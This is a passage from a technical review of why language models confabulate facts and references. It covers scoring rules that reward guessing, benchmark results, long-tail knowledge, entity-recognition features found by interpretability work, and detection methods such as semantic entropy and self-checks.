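| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but reduced accuracy in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the stated penalty, the safeguard improved every score.

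The safeguard also helped at stated penalties of 0, 3 and 9. At zero penalty, where abstaining has no benefit, the model chose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. Without the safeguard, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

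The experiment shows how scoring could affect a developer's choice of method. It doesn't show that a model trained on open rubrics would confabulate less in ordinary use, because Kalai and colleagues trained no models and users rarely say how serious an error would be. Their scoring also has only three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained), so it has no separate category for a hedged answer or a true but less exact one.

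### Requests that leave no room for doubt

A user's request can have the same effect as a scoring rule. The Mata case and Naser's study suggest that a model may cite nothing until a user asks for cases or references, but neither shows how much the request itself increases fabrication.

Kalai and colleagues tested pressure to answer more directly, using a zero-penalty instruction that told models to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini had abstained on most SimpleQA questions, but with this instruction it abstained on only 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, almost ten additional wrong answers for each additional correct one. The instruction also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%.

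This instruction asked for a guess but didn't specify how detailed it should be. A request such as "give the exact date and a source" may have a similar effect if a model treats a less exact answer as a failure to comply. To measure that effect, researchers would need to ask for the same facts with and without a demand for detail.

### How models in late 2026 trade accuracy against errors

AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident. Jackson and colleagues report three measures, where c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions:

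- Accuracy is c/(c + p + i + a).
- Hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a).
- The overall score is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A hallucination rate of 70% therefore means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time, instead of abstaining or giving a partially correct one. It doesn't mean that 70% of all the model's answers are false.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

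Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The missing figures can be estimated from the published measures. The last row applies a 3-point penalty for each error to the same results.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
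|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Overall score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher if the penalty is larger. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic used the same penalty of 1 in its system card (the safety and performance report) for Claude Opus 4.6.

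A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate is not enough by itself. Before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Knowing more or knowing its limits

A model can make fewer errors by learning more facts or by getting better at recognising which facts it lacks. Yona and colleagues argue that, for models without search tools, most of the progress has come from learning more facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, most leading models rarely declined to answer, so they gave wrong answers to most of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. The models with fewer errors made fewer because they declined much more often, including on some questions they would have answered correctly.

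Gemini 3 Pro fits this account. It scored 13 on AA-Omniscience in late 2025, well ahead of the next model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the lead mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. These figures imply that the model still answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

Yona and colleagues suspect that recognising gaps in knowledge is inherently harder, because a model can be well calibrated without being able to identify which of its answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

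Yona and colleagues estimated the effect of this problem with a simulated model that was well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.71, within the range that studies have reported for real models. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only when the AUC reached 0.95. They say that developers are often unwilling to accept such losses, so their models keep guessing.

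The October 2026 results suggest that at least one model has become fairly good at recognising gaps in its knowledge. About 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's clearly right or wrong answers were right. If it had abstained at random, it would probably have got about 93% of the skipped questions right too, but no model on the test gets more than 68% right overall. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore abstain mainly on questions it would have got wrong. These scores don't show how many correct answers it also withholds.

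## Rare names and the model's sense of recognising them

A model needs some internal sign of which answers it lacks in order to decline the right questions. For questions about people, places and publications, one such sign is whether it recognises the name. Researchers have made models decline questions about famous athletes by weakening this sign, and invent facts about athletes who don't exist by strengthening it. But a model can recognise a name without having the fact that the user asked for.

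### What training leaves behind about a rare name

A long-tail entity is a person, place, paper or court case that the training text rarely mentions. A model may have retained no details about it, but can still infer a likely country from a surname, a likely court and year from a docket number, and the kind of answer to give from the question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It answered "Berlin, Germany". Barnhorst was an American basketball player, and the model lacked basic facts about him. It may have based its answer only on his German-looking surname.

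The same kind of inference could supply every part of an invented biography. A model given a German surname and the word "player" can generate a birthplace, a club and a league that all fit.

When a model has even less information to draw on, it defaults to common answers. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked models for references on 24 topics. The small model Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. The even smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

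A model that invents an answer may still have some trace of the right one. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports that when fourteen models failed to produce a name from its definition, they could usually recognise it. Among failures with a clear result, recognised names outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Recognising a name is easier than producing it, so some confabulations may replace facts that the model stored but couldn't retrieve.

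### How accuracy depends on frequency

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested on its own training data was BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. It answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

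The singleton bound covers facts that appear once in the training data, but these results suggest that models also miss many facts that appear several times. The exact number of times a fact appears is uncertain, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

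Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had few.

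Other early studies found similar results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that models were unreliable when recalling less popular facts and that looking up a document worked in those cases. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B became steadily less accurate as subjects became rarer. Even on popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly.

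Smith and colleagues measured the effect of model size and frequency together on newer models. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, and fitted a formula to the results of 16 open models:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the training text covers it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), keeps the score between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's predictions for the topics with the most and the fewest works.

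| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The formula explains about 60% of the variation, so individual models can differ from it considerably. It also describes a correlation, and it applies only to references.

Larger models do reach further into obscure literature. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. But even the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.)

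Scale has therefore narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a test of five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 rare facts in Arabic and English. Each model lacked 67% to 93% of the facts in each language, and larger models in the same family still lacked most of them. The models lacked largely the same facts. In comparisons of two models, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one lacked were missing from both. The models reasoned up to twice as long about facts they lacked, but at least 98.8% of that reasoning ended in a wrong answer.

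A model that knows less about a subject doesn't necessarily make up more about it. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 supplied 39% of the recorded facts about the most popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular. The share of its statements that were correct fell only slightly, from 79% to 76%, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 63% to 51%. GPT-5.4 mostly said less about obscure subjects, while DeepSeek V3.2 was also wrong more often.

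### How a model recalls a fact

At each layer, a network represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes how a model uses these states to complete a sentence such as "LeBron James was born in the city of":

1. Early layers enrich the hidden state of the name's last token with associated information, such as a sport, teams and a nationality.
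2. Attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, carries the relation ("was born in") to the position where the answer will begin.
3. In the upper layers, attention at that position extracts the matching attribute from the enriched name.

Two experiments support this account. In one, replacing the name's hidden states with versions from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete, reduced successful extraction by up to half. In the other, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among possible tokens in the name's own hidden state, and attention then moved it to first place.

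Ferrando and colleagues found a similar process in two Gemma 2 models and examined what individual attention components extract. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one component promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, but also "Niagara". For the German town of Detmold, it promoted "Westfalen", "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen". Even for these names, the model extracts loose associations along with facts.

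For a rare name, the early layers can add little beyond what the name itself suggests. If the upper layers still extract an attribute, it will probably be one of these loose associations, such as Germany for Barnhorst. This would explain why an invented attribute is the right type and suits the name. But the model does respond differently to names it doesn't recognise. Ferrando and colleagues found that the components that extract attributes attended less to unknown names than to known ones.

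### Features for known and unknown names

To find what causes this difference, Ferrando and colleagues collected the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked each model for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

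They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features". Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and many features correspond to something a person can describe. For every feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. The best features worked across all four types of name and came from the middle layers. These are some of the examples for Gemma 2 2B:

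| Known-name feature active | Unknown-name feature active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between these features and the probability of each token in ordinary web text. They checked this because "Yellow Submarine" is a more likely phrase than "Turquoise Submarine", so the features might only have reflected how predictable the words are.

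The features are far from perfect detectors, though. Among the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, although the models should have had no facts about these songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts.

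The next step was to test whether the features affect behaviour. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

new state = old state + α × direction

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions for each type of unknown name. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of the questions. When they altered its weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model decline only slightly less often, but could still cause it to confabulate. When asked about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the unmodified model declined to answer, but the model with a strengthened known-name feature invented an answer.

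Steering also changed the recall process. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, even when the name was well known, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also influenced how the chat model declined to answer. The base model therefore distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, even though base models seldom express doubt. Post-training seems to have linked this existing distinction to declining to answer.

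Most of these experiments compared answering with declining, not exact answers with vague ones. The Barnhorst question is a small exception. Weak steering changed the answer from "Berlin, Germany" to "Germany", and doubling the steering produced a reply that the model had no access to such details. One example can't show that weaker recognition generally makes answers less specific, but it is a reason to test whether it does.

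### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated it with a replacement model built from 30 million features and traced how the features affected one another and the output.

Without the usual chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and went on to describe the game. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so the model appears to decline by default and must suppress that response to answer. Another group of features, for unfamiliar names, also seems to be active by default and strengthens the "can't answer"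 features.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features connected with him activate a third group of features, for known names and known answers. This group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

Steering mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests to Lindsey and colleagues that they found only part of the mechanism.

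### A familiar name without the fact

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

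None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer. It had originally named a real paper from Karpathy's field, deep learning, that he didn't write, so it had associated him with the right field without recalling one of his papers.

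A researcher's name may appear in thousands of documents, while only a few mention a particular paper of theirs or their birthday. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted whether the model would answer correctly. A model that answers because the name is familiar is therefore relying on a poor guide to whether it has learned a rare fact about that person.

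Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, observed the same mismatch in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. Each model read one-sentence questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each of four types, including athletes. Before the model had written a word of its answer, its internal activity already separated famous from invented names almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.95), even in the smallest model. Factual accuracy developed much later:

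| Model size | Famous athletes described correctly in all five answers, out of 42 | The same under more lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict grading counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but in most failures the small models recognised and correctly identified the person, then added invented achievements. For example, one answer credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship, which he has never won.

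If partial familiarity is the problem, models should confabulate most about names of middling frequency. *HalluLens* (2025) found this pattern with questions about invented businesses and events in real places. Models declined to answer less often and invented more when the place was of middling frequency than when it was rare or very common. A model may notice that it lacks information about a rare place, and it may know enough about a common one to tell that the business doesn't exist.

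Some errors about famous subjects come from strong but false associations the model has stored, rather than from the misfire.

### How widely the mechanism applies

Evidence for the full mechanism, in which the model declines by default unless recognition suppresses that response, comes mainly from a handful of questions to one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. They present these examples only to show that such mechanisms exist, so the Karpathy case shows one way a confabulation can arise, but not what share of invented references arise that way.

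Ferrando and colleagues tested far more names, but their results also varied between models. Steering had weaker effects on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than on Gemma 2 2B. In the Llama model, strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce how often it declined to answer.

An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, casts some doubt on how compact the mechanism is. The post identifies 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin sentence at twice their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. Removing them from the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by a similar amount.

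The post concludes that recognition in this model is spread over thousands of features, but the experiment tests this only loosely. Features specific to Michael Jordan probably include some for basketball, so adding them may have given the model the answer rather than a sense of familiarity. The experiment also used a base model, which doesn't decline to answer by default, so there was no such default for recognition to suppress.

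The clearest support comes from *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), in which Brzezinka steered a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, along a single direction in its activations that separated famous athletes from obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of famous athletes the model declined to describe from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Steering in random directions at the same strength never made the model decline and usually produced broken text. The test used only 42 athletes of each kind, and Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes, which may exaggerate the effect.

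Recognition alone doesn't make a model decline. In three other models in the study, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, Brzezinka could distinguish real from invented names in the models' activity (with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93), yet none of the three declined once in 1,600 answers. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar division in a wider group of models. Some often declined to describe little-known people, and others always wrote a confident biography.

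The ability to recognise names therefore seems to be common, at least in small and medium-sized open models, but whether a model acts on it depends on how developers trained that model. It can also depend on the subject. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer between 52% and 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a learned caution about biographies that acts in addition to recognition.

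## Signs of invention in the model's output

Some models detect that a name is unfamiliar and still write a confident biography, so developers can't rely on a model to decline whenever it lacks a fact. They can instead look for signs of uncertainty in its output, which doesn't require reading its hidden states. They can record the token probabilities, sample the answer again and compare, ask the model whether its answer is true, or look for hedges in the wording.

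### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the model computes them anyway in order to write. A system can score an answer of N tokens by its average log probability:

score = (1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they are long. Perplexity carries the same information as this average. Token entropy also takes into account the tokens the model didn't choose.

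False answers score lower than true ones, but often not by much. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for an old GPT-3 model's answers to 1,000 questions. True answers averaged −0.128 and false ones −0.280, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.88 and 0.76. As in the made-up Henderson reference, most tokens are predictable, so the few guesses don't lower the average much.

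Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The entropy over these answers is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and all of it comes from the wording.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. A developer can instead run the text through an open model and use that model's probabilities. But *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

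### Agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy removes the differences in wording. Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford made the method widely known in 2024 with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model judges this.
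3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), where P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x) over all answers s in group c

Here x is the question and c is a group of sampled answers that share one meaning. If the token probabilities are hidden, a system can estimate P(c | x) as the share of samples in c. Farquhar and colleagues found that this count-based version worked about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

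Suppose a model gives ten answers for an engineer's date of birth. If all ten dates differ, each has a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If nine agree and one differs, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33 nats. If all ten agree, it is zero. The count-based score for ten samples can't exceed 2.30, so it can't distinguish ten equally likely dates from 365, whose true entropy is 5.90.

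The main drawback is the extra computation. The system must generate ten extra answers and compare them, which can take up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another if all ten differ.

The 2024 study tested six open models, which are now old, on five sets of questions covering subjects such as trivia, life sciences and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings.

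Long answers need an extra step because two sampled biographies of the same person may cover different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it multiplies the computation by the number of claims, which is one reason researchers have turned to probes on hidden states.

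Later results vary widely. Tao and colleagues measured a version of semantic entropy on SimpleQA for eight newer models and found AUCs from 0.67 to 0.82. For the two largest open models they tested in detail, ordinary perplexity did better than semantic entropy in five of six comparisons. Grouping answers by meaning probably helps most when the wording varies a lot. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its benchmark, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features.

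A quicker check needs only one extra answer. Joo and colleagues asked each question again, but started the model's reply with "I am not sure but it could be". On the 1,000 questions mentioned above, the second answer agreed with the first in 88% of cases where the first was true and 45% where it was false. Flagging answers that changed would therefore catch about 55% of the false ones and wrongly flag about 12% of the true ones. Starting the reply with "It must be" had a similar effect, so the check doesn't seem to depend on expressing doubt.

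### How exact an answer could be

Semantic entropy depends on what counts as the same answer. A system could group sampled dates by day, year or decade, and the entropy at each level would show how precisely the samples agree.

| Ten sampled dates of birth | Entropy by day | By year | By decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different days in 1879 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| One day in each year of the 1870s | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
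| Nine times 10 March 1879, once 2 June 1912 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the model's answers vary widely in the day but always give the same year, so it could answer "1879". In the second row, it could answer "the 1870s". A system that measured only the entropy by day would treat these two cases alike and might withhold both answers.

The standard method compares answers at a single level of detail, which can cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were 1 October 1998 and others were just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups. It then flagged a confabulation, even though all the samples had the same year, which was the reference answer.

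Zero entropy in ten samples does not prove that the model assigns all its probability to one answer. If a model gives 1879 a probability of 0.8, all ten samples will be 1879 about 11% of the time.

### Why agreement tracks accuracy in base models

Agreement among a model's samples is a useful signal only if it correlates with accuracy. In base models it usually does, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to the training loss. If a base model gives answers with the same meaning in 70% of its samples, but is right on only 60% of such questions, it could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most common answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

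This explanation depends on the assumption, not fully proved, that training finds these improvements when they are easy to learn. To make such an improvement, the model has to change its probabilities from the first word of the answer, so it has to predict its own likely answer in advance.

Reinforcement learning and DPO can break this mechanism because they optimise rewards or preferences instead of the prediction loss, so nothing in them pushes a model's agreement towards its accuracy. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can also break it, because the model often can't predict its answer until it has done that reasoning.

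Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Base models' short answers were well calibrated in mathematics too, and their calibration didn't depend much on model size. The table gives Qwen3-8B's calibration error (roughly the average gap between agreement and accuracy) on a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems.

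| Form of answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 means that the post-trained model gave nearly the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. The error is this large because few of these problems can be solved without intermediate steps. Base models that used chain-of-thought tended to be underconfident, as their most common answer was right more often than how often they gave it implied. Nakkiran and colleagues tested chain-of-thought only on mathematics, so these results don't show how it affects calibration on names and dates.

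Not all post-training damages calibration. In three related versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimises the prediction loss.

Even poorly calibrated agreement between a chatbot's samples can be useful. If the samples agree 95% of the time when the chatbot is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement overstates its accuracy but still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

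### Inventions that recur in every sample

Samples can agree on a wrong answer, because agreement measures only how concentrated the model's probabilities are. If a model gives one wrong date a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all repeat it about 60% of the time, and the semantic entropy calculated from them will then be zero. A model that has no facts about a person can still assign a high probability to one answer, such as the birthplace that a surname suggests.

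In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats across samples. They took four open models' greedy answers to trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Each detector then had to separate either the self-consistent errors or the inconsistent ones from correct answers.

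| Signal | AUC on errors that vary | AUC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy's detection performance drops the most, often below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The model repeats a self-consistent error across samples, so the error's entropy is at or near zero. Some correct answers vary between samples and therefore look less certain than the error.

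Larger models made fewer errors that varied when the same question was repeated, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as small models, or slightly more often. If this trend continues, checks that compare a model's repeated answers will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

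A second model can often help detect invention, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong in the same way. Similarly, Naser found that 95.6% of the works cited by three or more models were real. But different models can also invent the same thing, as the recurring package names show.

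### The model's judgement of its own answer

A system can also show the model its answer and ask whether the answer is true. The score, known as P(True), is the probability the model gives to the reply "True". This takes one short extra call, though some versions also show the model alternative answers, which the system has to sample first.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A model that assigns equal probability to all 365 birthdays can't name the right day, but it has enough information to say that any particular day is probably wrong. However, a model may not use that information when asked to check an answer, and a detail that seemed plausible when the model wrote it may seem plausible again.

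In the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUC of 0.698 and seemed to improve with model size. More recently, Tao and colleagues reported lower AUCs of 0.49 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.60 for the larger Qwen3-235B on SimpleQA. Different prompts may explain part of the drop.

Another option is to ask the model for a numerical confidence rating along with its answer. This takes only a few extra tokens and doesn't require access to probabilities, but how well it works depends on the model. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-5-nano, 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

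### Questioning a model about its references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, each write 1,000 titles on 200 computer science topics. They labelled a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing, and these labels matched those of each of four experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. By this test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented, compared with 59.6% to 76.7% for the other models.

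Researchers questioned each model about titles it had generated. They asked directly, ten times, whether the work existed, and scored the share of "yes" answers. They also asked, in three separate sessions, who wrote it, and then had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. This indirect method comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. For one title, a model named four authors in one session and three entirely different people in another.

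For GPT-4, the best direct question had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two kinds worked best for every model, but the methods worked poorly on the smallest models.

When asked directly, models tended to confirm that a plausible work existed, such as a survey of a well-known topic. The indirect question failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect question also wrongly marked real papers as invented when the model couldn't recall their authors.

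Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models have information that could prevent many invented references, so the fault may lie partly in how they generate text. The experiment supports the first point better than the second. Inconsistent answers about who wrote a work show that the model has no stable record of it, but they appear only after several further questions, and the model may not be able to use that information while writing the title. The method was also expensive, at about $74 to run every test on GPT-4's titles, or 7 cents per title, at 2023 prices.

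Newer work has found signs that are easier to check. Naser trained a small classifier only on the text of each reference, and it separated invented references from real ones with an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 for models left out of its training data. The date alone can also be informative. *GhostCite* reports that 28% of references dated 2000 were invented, rising to 99% of those dated 2025.

Looking up a reference, though, is usually better than relying on any of these signals, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed flagged references to human reviewers. Questioning the model is more useful for claims that no index covers.

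### Hedges

Hedges are the only one of these signals that an ordinary reader sees. They take no extra work to detect, but they are weak evidence of which answers are wrong.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with public weights: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. They asked 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered at temperature 0, with no instruction to express doubt, and two raters graded the answers for accuracy and wording.

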